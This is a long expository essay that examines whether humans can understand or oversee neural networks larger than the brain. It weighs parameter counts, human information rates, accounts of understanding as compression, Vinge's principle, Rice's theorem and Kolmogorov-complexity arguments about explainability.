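# Can people understand an AI network that is larger than the human brain or changes faster than people do?

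## The claim and the terms it uses

Modern AI systems are artificial neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Engineers write the procedure that finds these numbers but do not choose them individually, and the finished network comes with no description of what each number does. Some computer scientists and philosophers argue that people can never understand a network that is large enough or changes quickly enough. The question matters for AI safety because many people who hope to control these systems assume that somebody can find out how they work.

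The weak form of the claim is that no person now understands these systems, and the strong form is that no person could. Yampolskiy (2019) made both claims in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, calling current networks "black boxes" and saying that some decisions of a superintelligent system, one far more intelligent than any person, will never be explainable "even in principle".

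The strong form of the claim does not follow from the weak one, because a trillion numbers could be unexplained for two different reasons. One is a practical limit, which more time, people, money or better tools could remove. The other is a structural limit, which follows from the kind of mind people have and which no amount of time, effort, tools or teamwork could remove. Either limit would leave the numbers unexplained today, so the claim that nobody could ever explain them needs an argument that the limit is structural.

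In *The limits of neuroscience*, an essay in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Mark Humphries argues that people can understand the brain only if there is a finite amount to know, they have physical access to it, and they can grasp what they find. Access could fail if a full account required recording a large fraction of a brain's neurons at once and light were the only way to do it, because the light would heat the tissue and change the activity under study. AI networks avoid nearly all of this problem. Anyone who has a network's file can read every number in it exactly and record each step of a calculation without disturbing it. A company can refuse to share the file, but that is a practical limit. For people who have the file, the remaining obstacle is either the amount of work or the limits of the human mind.

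### Networks, weights and activations

A neural network consists of simple units, usually in layers, each of which passes numbers on to the next. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a fixed rule to the total:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Suppose a unit has two inputs with weights 0.5 and −2, adds a constant of 1, and turns negative totals into zero. Inputs of 3 and 1 give 1.5 − 2 + 1, so the unit outputs 0.5. Inputs of 3 and 2 give −1.5, so it outputs zero. The weights and the constant, which stay the same in both cases, are parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network does (people often call all of them weights). The outputs, 0.5 and zero, are activations, temporary values that the network computes while processing one input.

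A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, takes in text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, passes the lists through dozens of layers, and produces a probability for every possible next token. A program then picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

The parameters get their values from training. They start out more or less random. The training program gives the network a stretch of text, compares its predicted probabilities with the token that really came next, and computes a single number for the error, the loss. It then works out, for every parameter at once, in which direction a small change would reduce the loss, and makes that change:

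new w = w − η · (∂L/∂w)

Here L is the loss and η (eta) sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step over an enormous amount of text. No one decides what a given weight is for, so the people who built a network can know all of its code and still be unable to say how it arrives at an answer.

From time to time the program saves a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint, to disk. The checkpoint stays fixed, so researchers can load it years later, run the same input through it as often as they like, and alter one weight to see what happens.

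"Internal dynamics" is a looser expression that covers changes on very different timescales. Activations change within fractions of a second during a run, while weights change over weeks or months of training. When many copies of a network run side by side and exchange messages, one copy's output also alters what the others do, even if no weights change. A brain's connections change strength while it is working, but most AI networks are trained and run separately, so a chatbot's weights normally stay fixed while people talk to it. The statement that a network "changes too fast to understand" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of change.

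### What "larger than the brain" means

*Does a label survive the loop?* (2026), a preprint on the physics of self-measuring systems, gives the usual textbook figures of 86 billion neurons in the brain and between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. It offers these only as orders of magnitude. Equivalent numbers for AI are harder to find because many companies keep the size of their strongest models secret. Gerke's *Large 4*, a report for the German site Hardwareluxx, gives a count of one trillion parameters for Large 4, a 2026 language model from the French company Mistral.

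A trillion-parameter network has about twelve times as many parameters as a human brain has neurons, but at most a hundredth as many as the brain has synapses. Synapses are the better comparison because a weight, like a synapse, sets how strongly one unit affects another. By that measure, the network is much smaller than the brain.

A parameter and a synapse are not equivalent units either. A parameter is a fixed number used in a multiplication, while a synapse is a living junction whose strength changes with use and whose signals depend on timing. One parameter can also serve many connections. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, point to image-recognition networks in which all the units of a layer share the same few weights, so the same parameter is used at every position in the picture. The human retina similarly contains many millions of neurons but only about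 100 types. A cell's type determines its connections, so a change to one gene can alter synapses at thousands of sites. Counting connections therefore overstates the number of independent settings, by an amount nobody knows well. The count is further complicated for Large 4, which Mistral describes as a mixture-of-experts model. Only some blocks of such a network process any one token, and according to Gerke about 49 billion of Large 4's trillion parameters are active at a time.

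One could compare information instead of parts. Zheng and Meister multiply 100 trillion synapses by about 5 bits for the strength of each to get some 50 terabytes, which they regard as a vast overestimate of what a brain stores. A network with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each, a common format, takes up 2 terabytes. They also estimate that a brain could take in under 4 gigabytes through the senses in a hundred years without sleep, and at most 0.8 gigabytes from the genome. The network is 400 times larger than that total of about 5 gigabytes, but this comparison is unfair because it sets the network's storage capacity against the brain's contents, and much of the network's capacity may be redundant too.

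Size is also a poor guide to how much a system knows. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Turing Award for his research on neural networks, said in a 2023 television interview that the biggest chatbots have 1 trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a person. He still thought the chatbots' connections probably held much more knowledge (Hogg, 2023, *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*).

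Whether a network is "larger than the brain" therefore depends on the unit, so a writer who uses the phrase should state the unit. The size argument doesn't need the phrase anyway. People understand things by reasoning about them rather than by matching them synapse for synapse, and they can take in and keep in mind far less than 50 terabytes.

### What a person can hold and take in

Working memory holds the things people keep in mind while using them. The psychologist George Miller put its capacity at 7 ± 2 items, a figure *Artificial Stupidity* repeats in a survey of human cognitive limits. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the true capacity is about four items, once experimenters stop people from rehearsing or grouping them. An item can be a single digit, but grouping can also make a whole familiar phrase or theorem into one item, so a limit of four items sets no obvious limit on how much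 each one contains.

The other figure is a rate. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Their standard example is a very fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. That is 2 words a second, at 5 characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, and 2 × 5 × 1 = 10. (Ordinary typists manage 51 words a minute, as The New York Times (2024) reported, which by the same sum is about 4 bits a second.) In general they take the uncertainty about what a person will do next, H(A), and subtract the part that remains for someone who knows the task and everything the person has done so far, H(A|C):

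I = H(A) − H(A|C)

Zheng and Meister use blindfolded speedcubing to argue that slow fingers don't explain the rate of about 10 bits a second. A competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a record-holder studied his for about 5.5 seconds, so he took in about 12 bits a second with hardly any movement to slow him down. Memory champions who learn the order of a shuffled pack of cards reach 18 bits a second. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to as much as 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is best read as an order of magnitude. Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* notes that they compiled the table from earlier studies and did not run a battery of experiments themselves.

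Researchers disagree about what the number measures. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, a paper on devices that connect brains to computers, Jiang (2026) accepts it as a rate of task-relevant choices. It therefore excludes how hard a typist presses a key, which doesn't change the text, and the fine muscular control that gets the finger to the key. Jiang adds that all the existing estimates come from behaviour and leave open whether a faster stream of plans or ideas underlies it. Zheng and Meister think there is no such stream. They regard the feeling of an inner life too rich to express as an illusion, which arises because a person could think any of a thousand things in the next second, so all of them seem present at once. They have decent evidence that central processing takes one task at a time (even chess grandmasters examine candidate moves one after another), but behaviour alone can't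 show how much processing happens within each step.

At 10 bits a second, one person would need about 50,000 years to read a trillion 16-bit parameters, so no one person could understand such a network by going through its numbers. It is less clear whether the rate rules out anything else. Fifty thousand people could finish the reading in a year, so the reading time by itself is a practical limit. Calling the limit structural requires a further claim, that fifty thousand people who each know a little of the network do not together understand it. A few bits can also convey a lot when they call up something the hearer already knows. Jiang makes this point about ordinary conversation, where a short sentence conveys rich content because both speakers share a language and a history. A low rate of intake limits how fast people can absorb arbitrary detail, but whether it also limits understanding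 depends on how much of a network is arbitrary detail.

### The argument in full

Put together, the case against human understanding has four premises:

1. Size: a mind cannot understand a system with more states or information than it can hold, and large AI networks have more than a human mind can hold.
2. Closure: some concepts that an AI uses are of a kind human minds cannot form.
3. Speed: an AI system can change faster than people can learn how it works.
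4. Oversight: people can oversee a system only if they understand its internal dynamics.

The conclusion is that people cannot understand such systems and therefore cannot oversee them.

No single text states the whole argument, which is assembled from several authors. Yampolskiy gives a version of the size argument, and he comes close to the oversight premise when he calls it essential for safety that people understand what AI systems are doing and why. The closure argument derives from the philosopher Colin McGinn, who was writing about consciousness and the human brain. Zheng and Meister, whose figure can be used in the speed argument, are neuroscientists asking why brains need so many neurons, though they also predict in passing that machines will eventually run roads at kilobits a second and that people should then stay off them.

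The premises about size, closure and speed are independent, and each is meant to be enough on its own to make a system impossible for people to understand. For example, a network small enough to study could still change every hour, while one that stayed the same for a century could be too big to understand or use a concept no human mind can form. A critic who wants to show that people can understand these systems therefore has to answer all three premises.

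If the arguments from size and closure hold, the limits they describe are structural. The limit from speed is only partly structural, because the human mind determines how fast people learn, but developers have some control over how fast a system changes and can slow it down or save a checkpoint.

The oversight premise links a failure of understanding to a failure of control, but it has no bearing on whether people can understand a network. It is why the other three premises (size, closure and speed) matter in practice, especially where the law requires human oversight. Someone could accept those three, reject the oversight premise, and conclude that people will have to supervise machines they don't understand. Anyone who accepted only the oversight premise would have a strong reason to pay for research into how networks work.

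## Understanding, predicting and explaining a system

The conclusion that people cannot understand large AI systems could mean several things, because people use "understand" for at least four abilities. A car engine shows how they differ. An engineer may have a complete model of the engine, in a file that gives the shape and position of every part. A new driver who has learned to pull over when the temperature gauge turns red can predict trouble without knowing anything about radiators. A mechanic knows what would change the engine's behaviour, for instance that replacing a faulty thermostat will bring the temperature down. The mechanic also knows why this works: a faulty thermostat can block the fluid that carries heat to the radiator. The driver and mechanic examples come from *Why We Care About Understanding* by Queloz and Beckmann (2026), who think that only the mechanic understands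 the engine.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts understanding with knowledge. A person can know that it is raining by looking outside, without knowing why or when it will stop, but understanding requires a grasp of how things are connected. On one common view, these connections are dependence relations, such as cause and effect. A feeling of insight isn't enough for understanding, since conspiracy theorists have it too.

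*Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence* (Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues, 2024) describes two more precise accounts of understanding. The philosopher Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a theory when they can tell roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation. Finnur Dellsén holds that people understand a phenomenon when they grasp a model of what depends on what. Dellsén comes closer to requiring a complete model, because he thinks a model is better the more dependencies it includes. But he adds that including more dependencies can make a model less accurate, so scientists sometimes do better by leaving some out.

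### Understanding as compression

In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), Wilkenfeld makes leaving things out central to his account of understanding. He noticed that students who have just crammed for a logic exam can sometimes recite a proof of 20 or 30 steps that their teacher has never memorised. The teacher remembers a few basic rules and rebuilds the proof from them. A fellow student of Wilkenfeld's once memorised a much longer proof and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step in the middle.

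Wilkenfeld concludes that understanding is a matter of compression, or describing something in fewer symbols. On this view, one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller, accurate representation. Understanding therefore comes in degrees. It also depends on context, because a fact that is useful for passing an exam may be useless for designing a new logic.

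A physicist who understands heat can't hold the motion of every molecule in her mind, so what she has in mind must be simpler. Wilkenfeld argues that when we say a person understands something, we can't mean that she has a mental state too complicated for a person to have. If he is right, all human understanding of complicated things is simplified, and a network isn't beyond understanding merely because it contains more than a person can hold in mind. But his argument doesn't show that every complicated thing has a useful simplification.

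Queloz and Beckmann accept that understanding and compression go together, but deny that they are identical. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have compressed Brahe's records by writing them in shorthand, but couldn't have used the shorthand to predict where Venus would be the following month, as Kepler could with his laws.

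They measure compression with a standard formula. Let L(D) be the number of bits needed to write out some data, L(M) the number needed to write out a model, and L(D|M) the number needed for whatever the model leaves unpredicted. The model compresses the data if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

One of their examples is a person who reports every hour whether it is raining. At one bit an hour, a year of reports takes 8,760 bits. Suppose that one cold front passes each day and always brings six hours of rain. The reporter then needs to give only the hour the rain starts, which takes 5 bits a day, or 1,825 a year. If writing down the rule takes another 500 bits, the total is 2,325, plus the bits needed to record any exceptions.

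Prediction makes compression possible, because nobody has to store what a model already predicts. Queloz and Beckmann therefore define understanding as having a mental model of how a domain is structured, one that makes prediction and compression possible. They call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding. To the objection that a program that makes .zip files compresses text without understanding it, they reply that the program finds real patterns, such as repeated strings of letters, but these are patterns in the spelling and contain no information about the subject. The same data can be compressible for several unrelated reasons. By the same reasoning, an engineer who halved the size of a network's file could still not know why the network answers as it does.

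A very short description can even make a subject harder to follow. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and "if" with a single symbol, the Sheffer stroke, where A ↑ B means "not both A and B". But the simple statement "A or B" then becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B). Queloz and Beckmann point out that L(M), the length of the description of the vocabulary, falls while L(D|M), the length of the statements written in it, rises, so a person who wants to reason about everyday matters is worse off. For someone studying logic itself, the discovery that one symbol is enough is a real advance, so whether a compression helps depends on what the person wants to do with it.

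Queloz and Beckmann also offer an explanation of why neural networks are hard to read. People have to teach and to convince others that they know what they are doing, so they favour short principles that they can state. A system trained only to predict doesn't have to do either. Queloz and Beckmann therefore expect it to end up with "opaque understanding", in which good predictions come from a model too complicated to communicate. They cite large climate models and today's neural networks as examples. They infer this from their theory and have no measurements to support it. Even if they are right, their explanation describes the form in which a network holds what it has learned. A simpler account of the network might still exist, as one did for Brahe's tables, which were also hard to read.

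### Models that are strictly false

If people can understand large systems only through simplified models, one might think that their understanding must always be second-rate. Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, argues that simplification can make understanding better. Her main example is the equation for an ideal gas:

pV = nRT

Here p is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, R a constant and T the temperature. The equation leaves out the forces between molecules, and the usual model behind it treats the molecules as spheres, which they are not. Physicists have a more accurate equation, in which N is the number of molecules and k another constant:

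pV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

Each further term reflects more detailed assumptions about the forces between molecules, and with enough terms the equation can be as accurate as anyone likes. Physicists still kept the simple version. Elgin thinks they were right to, because its success at low pressure shows that those forces hardly matter there. A physicist who looked only at the long equation could easily miss that.

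The philosopher Angela Potochnik attributes the use of idealised models to the complexity of nature and the limits of human minds. Elgin accepts both reasons but doesn't think they fully explain it. Nobody knows how to fully solve the equations for exactly how a drop of water breaks away from a tap. Elgin argues that even someone who solved them would not see from the solution that gravity is irrelevant at the breaking point, or that other liquids break in the same shape. She writes in the abstract of a talk, *Models in Scientific Understanding*, that even an omniscient God would do well to use idealised models.

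That last claim is doubtful, since an omniscient being would presumably know the patterns as well as the details. Michael Strevens, another philosopher of science, claims more cautiously that false assumptions are harmless when they concern things that make no difference to the result. Either view is enough to answer the objection that a simplified account of an AI network can't count as understanding because it is not exactly true.

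On both views, which details make no difference depends on the question. Economists can treat car buyers as perfectly rational when they study total sales, but Elgin notes that this model would be useless to a psychologist who wants to know why teenage boys like flashy cars. Similarly, a simplified account of a network might explain its ordinary answers but leave out whatever produces a rare and dangerous one.

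### Testing the accounts on hard cases

Someone with all the weights of Large 4, the trillion-parameter model described earlier, could in principle work through its calculations with a pencil. At one multiplication a second, without sleep, she would need roughly 1,500 years to get through the 49 billion or so parameters active for a single token. With unlimited patience, she would have a complete model of the network and could work out its probabilities exactly. She could also find the effect of changing one weight by repeating the whole calculation. But she wouldn't know why the network favours one word over another, or which weight to change to get a different word.

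Wilkenfeld compares the student who memorised a proof to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The person with the pencil is in much the same position. She has compressed nothing, so on Wilkenfeld's account she understands very little, and Queloz and Beckmann would add that she has no mental model of how the network is organised. This seems right, and it means that a complete model and exact predictions, even together, are not enough for understanding.

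Anyone can use a weather program to predict tomorrow's rain without understanding the weather. Wilkenfeld says that a person who only knows which button to press understands little, however good the forecasts are. He treats scientists who rely on computers differently, because they can tell what kind of result to expect, know the theory well enough to use the program properly, and remember what earlier calculations showed. People don't usually conclude that a scientist has stopped understanding her subject when her computer freezes.

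People can also understand a system without being able to predict it. Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, considers a pinball bouncing among disks. Physicists understand each bounce well, but uncertainty about the ball's position grows exponentially. Even if the initial uncertainty is only the size of an atom, after surprisingly few bounces nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next disk. Better engineering would not remove this limit, because quantum mechanics rules out placing the ball more precisely.

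People can also predict and explain how a gas behaves without a complete model of it. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and nobody could predict where any of them will be a second from now. Yet a physicist knows that halving the volume at a constant temperature doubles the pressure, and she can explain why. The molecules are packed twice as densely, so they hit each patch of wall twice as often. This qualifies as understanding under all the accounts above.

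A few quantities such as temperature are enough to describe the overall behavior of a huge number of molecules, because the differences between the molecules average out. This example often encourages people who hope to understand large networks, and it shows that a huge number of parts is not a barrier by itself. But it should not encourage them too much, because training gives every weight in a network its own value, and there is no general guarantee that the differences between weights average out too.

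### Predicting a stronger chess player

A person can also understand a system without being able to predict it when the system is better at a task than they are. Chess is the standard example. As Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* explains, anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, could play at least as well by making those moves. A weaker player therefore can't predict them all. The general form of this idea is called Vinge's principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

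An observer can still predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines watching Garry Kasparov play a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. In any position, he would guess the same move for both, the one that looks best to him. His belief that Kasparov is stronger still has content, because it leads him to expect that Kasparov will win.

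A commenter in *seq rerun belief in intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, objected that this is nothing special, since nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin but everyone can predict that about half of many tosses will be heads. Unpredictable steps do often lead to a predictable result, as they do in a gas. But the forecast about coins works because the tosses are independent and average out, while the forecast about Kasparov depends on knowing what he is trying to achieve, because he adjusts each move to his opponent's play.

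Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns the chess example into a general proof. He claims that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict what a system smarter than any human will do to reach its goals, even if they know the goals. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
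3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition a superintelligence is smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The step from 1 to 2 depends on the words "precisely and consistently". A person who predicts a chess engine's move correctly nine times out of ten will still lose if the move they miss wins the game. Someone who knows only that the engine will attack on the king's side can't copy its play. Rough or occasional predictions therefore don't lead to a contradiction, and Yampolskiy agrees that people may be able to predict better than chance.

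The proof shows that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, but people may still be able to predict particular ones. *What is Vinge’s principle?* gives noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) as an exception, because people can learn to play it perfectly and no machine can do better. People can also be sure of a great deal about a machine that plays far better than they do. A novice can't predict a chess program's moves, but knows that it won't knock the board over.

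The step from 2 to 3 also has a gap. Someone with a copy of Deep Blue's program could work out its next move by hand, given enough time. That person would choose the same move as Deep Blue without being good at chess. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* similarly argues that, for machines like Deep Blue, the principle holds only under time limits. The proof needs a time limit, or a rule that the prediction must come from the person's own skill. Time is usually limited in practice, so the gap matters more for claims about what is impossible in principle than for the safety of a working system.

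Yampolskiy distinguishes unpredictability from unexplainability. Chess players often miss a winning move but see why it wins once somebody shows them the next few moves. Yampolskiy's proof of unpredictability is irrelevant to whether people could follow an explanation of a superintelligence's decision after the decision was made.

### Rice's theorem and computational irreducibility

Yampolskiy also cites two results from the theory of computation that apply to all programs, intelligent or not. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. It states that if some programs have a certain behavior and others don't, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behavior.

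For example, no checker can tell correctly, for every program, whether it will ever print "yes". If such a checker existed, it could also be used to find out whether any given program P ever finishes. One could write a new program that runs P, hides its output and then prints "yes". The new program would print "yes" exactly when P finishes, so checking it would show whether P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

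The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but people can still work out what some individual programs will do. For example, a one-line program that prints "yes" can be understood just by reading it. Programmers can also choose to write programs whose behaviour is easy to prove, and the theorem doesn't apply to a checker that is allowed to answer "don't know".

Rice's theorem does not apply to a single run of a language model, because the run ends after a fixed number of calculations and only a finite number of texts fit into the model. In principle, one could answer any question about a single run by trying every text. This is impossible in practice, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ texts of just ten tokens. The theorem does apply to the class of networks that run in a loop with unlimited memory, though not to each network in that class. It also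 limits every procedure that a computer can carry out, including those of a superintelligent machine, so it is a poor basis for a claim about the limits of human minds in particular.

A process is computationally irreducible, Lawrence and colleagues explain, if the only way to learn its outcome is to simulate every step. The idea comes from the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. Planetary motion, by contrast, has a shortcut, because an astronomer can put a date into a formula and get a planet's position without working through the days in between. Wolfram's best-known examples of irreducible processes are cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its neighbours. The rule may fit on one line, but finding the millionth row may require computing all the rows before it.

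If a large AI system is irreducible, people can't know exactly what it will do without running it. They can run it from a checkpoint somewhere it can do no harm, but a test covers only the situations people thought to try. They may also be able to predict its behaviour in outline. Yampolskiy quotes a study by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that irreducible processes can be predictable at a coarser level of description that ignores small-scale details. People can also explain why something happened even if they had no shortcut for predicting it. For example, someone who knows the rule of a cellular automaton can explain the colour of any cell from the row above it.

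### Which kind of understanding is in dispute

If understanding a network means having a complete model of it in one head, the claim that nobody could understand a very large one is nearly trivial, because nobody lives long enough even to read all its parameters. By that standard, nobody understands a litre of air either. The claim is almost as easy to defend if understanding means predicting every action of a more capable agent. If people could foresee the agent's every move in time to make it themselves, the agent would hardly count as more capable.

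The claim is open to dispute if understanding means knowing what would change a network's behaviour and why, in enough detail to answer the question at hand. None of the proofs above rules out this kind of understanding. Whether people can achieve it depends on whether large networks have descriptions that are short enough to think with and still accurate about the behaviour that matters, or are incompressible, meaning that no shorter description would be accurate enough.

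## Can a mind model something larger than itself?

According to the size argument, a mind cannot understand a system with more states or information than the mind can hold. If the argument is sound, we can show that people cannot understand some systems just by counting, without looking inside them. Yampolskiy gives two versions, one that compares the number of states in two minds and one that likens an explanation to a compressed file. Both use the pigeonhole principle: a postman who sorts more letters than he has pigeonholes must put at least two letters in the same hole.

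### Counting states

Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, sets out the version about states, and his 2019 paper repeats it. It has five steps:

1. Every mind is equivalent to a program, and every program corresponds to a whole number, so each mind is finite.
2. There are infinitely many possible minds, so some have far more states than others.
3. A human mind has a finite number of states.
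4. Some possible minds therefore have more states than a human mind.
5. By the pigeonhole principle, no human mind can fully understand them.

The last step needs a premise that Yampolskiy doesn't state, namely that fully understanding a system takes a separate mental state for each of its states. Given that premise, if the system has more states than the person, at least two of its states must share a mental state, and the person can't tell them apart.

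This premise equates full understanding with knowing every detail. Yampolskiy's own proof that there are infinitely many minds shows how strict that is. He imagines a mind with a favourite number, copies the mind, adds one to the number, and repeats this forever. Eventually the number has more digits than any person could remember. A psychologist might know exactly how such a mind perceives, reasons and decides, but not all the digits of its number. She would fail the pigeonhole test even though the missing digits would hardly ever matter.

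The number of states is also a poor measure of how hard a system is to understand. A one-line program that counts upwards goes through as many states as its memory allows, yet it is easy to understand. Yampolskiy accepts that some minds have very short descriptions while others are as patternless as random digits, and he suggests measuring a mind's complexity by the length of its shortest description. That is a better measure, and the other version of his argument depends on it.

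### Explanation as compression

Yampolskiy uses "unexplainability" to mean that no explanation of certain decisions can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. His example is a network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to approve or refuse a mortgage. An explanation that listed all hundred facts and every weight would be a copy of the network and no use to the applicant. One that named only the two most important facts would be easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

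How much this inaccuracy matters depends on how close the decision is. Suppose that the lender approves any score above zero, that missed payments and a low income together give an applicant −50, and that the other 98 facts could add or subtract at most 20. The two facts then fully explain the refusal, because the other 98 could not have reversed it. If the two facts had given −5, the other 98 could have reversed the refusal, and the same explanation would be misleading. So an explanation can leave out most of a calculation and still be exactly right about the decision, as long as the decision isn't close.

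Yampolskiy argues that a useful explanation must be simpler than the complete model but keep everything relevant to the decision. He therefore treats explaining as a form of lossless compression, and no method of lossless compression can shorten every file. For example, there are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter strings: the empty one, two of one bit and four of two bits. Any method that shortened all eight would have to give two of them the same code, and nobody could tell which one to restore.

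For longer strings the shortage of codes is severe. Shortening a string of n bits by 10 bits or more means giving it a code of at most n − 10 bits, and the number of such codes is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ = 2ⁿ⁻⁹ − 1

There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ codes that are at least 10 bits shorter, so fewer than 1 in 512 of the strings can have such a code. Fewer than 1 in 500 million can have a code that is at least 30 bits shorter. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses the same count to put an upper limit on how many functions are simple enough to serve as explanations.

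But a fact about almost all strings may not hold for the ones people care about. Almost all strings are random and have no pattern to exploit, while English text has many. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) gives the extreme case of "01" written a million times, which a one-line program can print. To apply the counting argument to AI, Yampolskiy needs a reason to think that trained networks are like random strings.

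### Are trained networks like random strings?

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a random string, K is about the length of the string. A network's weights, however, come from running a training program on some data, beginning with values that a short program can generate from a single number, the seed. Someone who had all of this could in principle repeat the training exactly and get the same weights, so (give or take a small constant)

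K(weights) ≤ code + data + seed

The code and the seed are short, but the training data are vast. If the data were short too, the weights would be nothing like a random string. A trillion words of English, at 5 characters a word and about 1 bit a character after compression, take up 5 trillion bits, or roughly 600 gigabytes. A network with a trillion parameters, such as Mistral's Large 4, takes up 1 terabyte at one byte per parameter. If its training text exceeds about 1.6 trillion words, as is common for large language models, the recipe is longer than the weights, and the formula no longer shows that the weights are compressible.

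Some evidence suggests that much of the detail in the weights is unnecessary. Suzuki and Wang mention that people store networks at 8 or even 4 bits a parameter instead of the usual 16. This compression loses some information, and at 4 bits each, a trillion parameters still take up 500 gigabytes.

Knowing K for a real network would be useful, but no procedure can compute it for every string. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) also cites a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which implies that every consistent formal system has a limit, and that the system can't prove that any particular string's complexity is above it. Finding a shorter description of a network proves that the network is compressible, but nobody can expect to prove that a large network is incompressible, even if it is. The counting argument shows that most possible settings of a trillion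 weights have no short description, but it can't show that any trained network is one of them.

Even a short recipe for producing the weights would not be enough for people to understand the network, because they need a short description of what it does, in terms they can reason with.

### What fits into a lifetime

The argument from states may not even apply to today's networks. Even a fiftieth of the 50 terabytes that Zheng and Meister regard as a vast overestimate of what a brain stores would give it at least as many states as a trillion-parameter network at one byte each. The size argument does better with the amount that a person can take in. Their figure for a century without sleep is 10 bits a second multiplied by the number of seconds:

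10 × 3.16 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁰ bits ≈ 4 gigabytes

One terabyte is 250 times as much. Reading even Large 4's predecessor, Large 3, would take a person about 170 lifetimes, because it has 675 billion parameters according to Mistral (2025).

Other ways of measuring give other rates. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that speech conveys about 39 bits a second. The rate is similar across 17 languages because those spoken faster carry less information per syllable. A century of listening at this rate would come to about 15 gigabytes. Suzuki and Wang convert a typical reading speed of 238 words a minute to about 4 billion bits a year, or 50 gigabytes in a century. Even at that rate, a terabyte would take twenty 100-year lifetimes to read. Their figure is generous because it counts every letter in full, though readers can guess many letters from the context.

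The senses are much faster. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites Zheng and Meister's estimate that they take in about a billion bits a second in total. At that rate, a person would take in a terabyte in a little over two hours, but would remember almost none of it, especially if it had no pattern. The record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, which Suzuki and Wang convert to at most 233,000 bits. A small network with 7 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, contains 240,000 times as much information.

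*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) points out that people have to acquire everything they know in well under a million hours of experience. A hundred years is about 877,000 hours. Better teaching could help people learn more in an hour, but it couldn't give them many more hours, so it couldn't remove the limit on how much of a network a single unaided person can learn weight by weight. That limit applies only to arbitrary detail.

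### How long must an exact explanation be?

Rao treats an AI system as a function f and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates it. He proves that if the shortest program for g is significantly shorter than the shortest program for f, then f and g must give different outputs for at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the program for g would also compute f, so the shortest program for f could not be longer than the one for g.

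The theorem doesn't establish how often the explanation is wrong, which could be once in a billion cases or in every second case. Rao therefore defines the smallest error that any explanation of at most k bits can achieve, which never rises as k grows. For smooth functions, he sets an upper limit on the length needed by dividing the range of inputs into a grid and recording one value for each cell. With ten divisions for each input, a function of two inputs needs 100 cells, and a function of a hundred inputs needs 10¹⁰⁰. Some functions have much shorter descriptions, because the method assumes nothing except smoothness. A function that adds up its hundred inputs, for example, can be described in one line. Rao also argues that explaining a model's behavior over a limited range of inputs can be much simpler than explaining it over all of them.

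Suzuki and Wang bring in how well the system performs. Leaving out some small terms, their inequality for a question x and a correct answer y is

−log Q(y|x) + L·|e| ≥ C(y|x)

Here Q(y|x) is the probability that the AI gives to the correct answer. The first term is small for a good AI. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 10 bits for a probability of 1/1,024. The explanation e has |e| characters of at most L bits each, and C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces the answer from the question.

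The inequality again follows from a compression argument. Someone with a perfect explanation can work out all the AI's probabilities and give likelier answers shorter codes, so that the correct answer takes about −log Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and the code together describe the correct answer, so they can't be shorter than its shortest description. If correct answers are complex and the AI is good at finding them, their codes are short, so the explanation has to be long.

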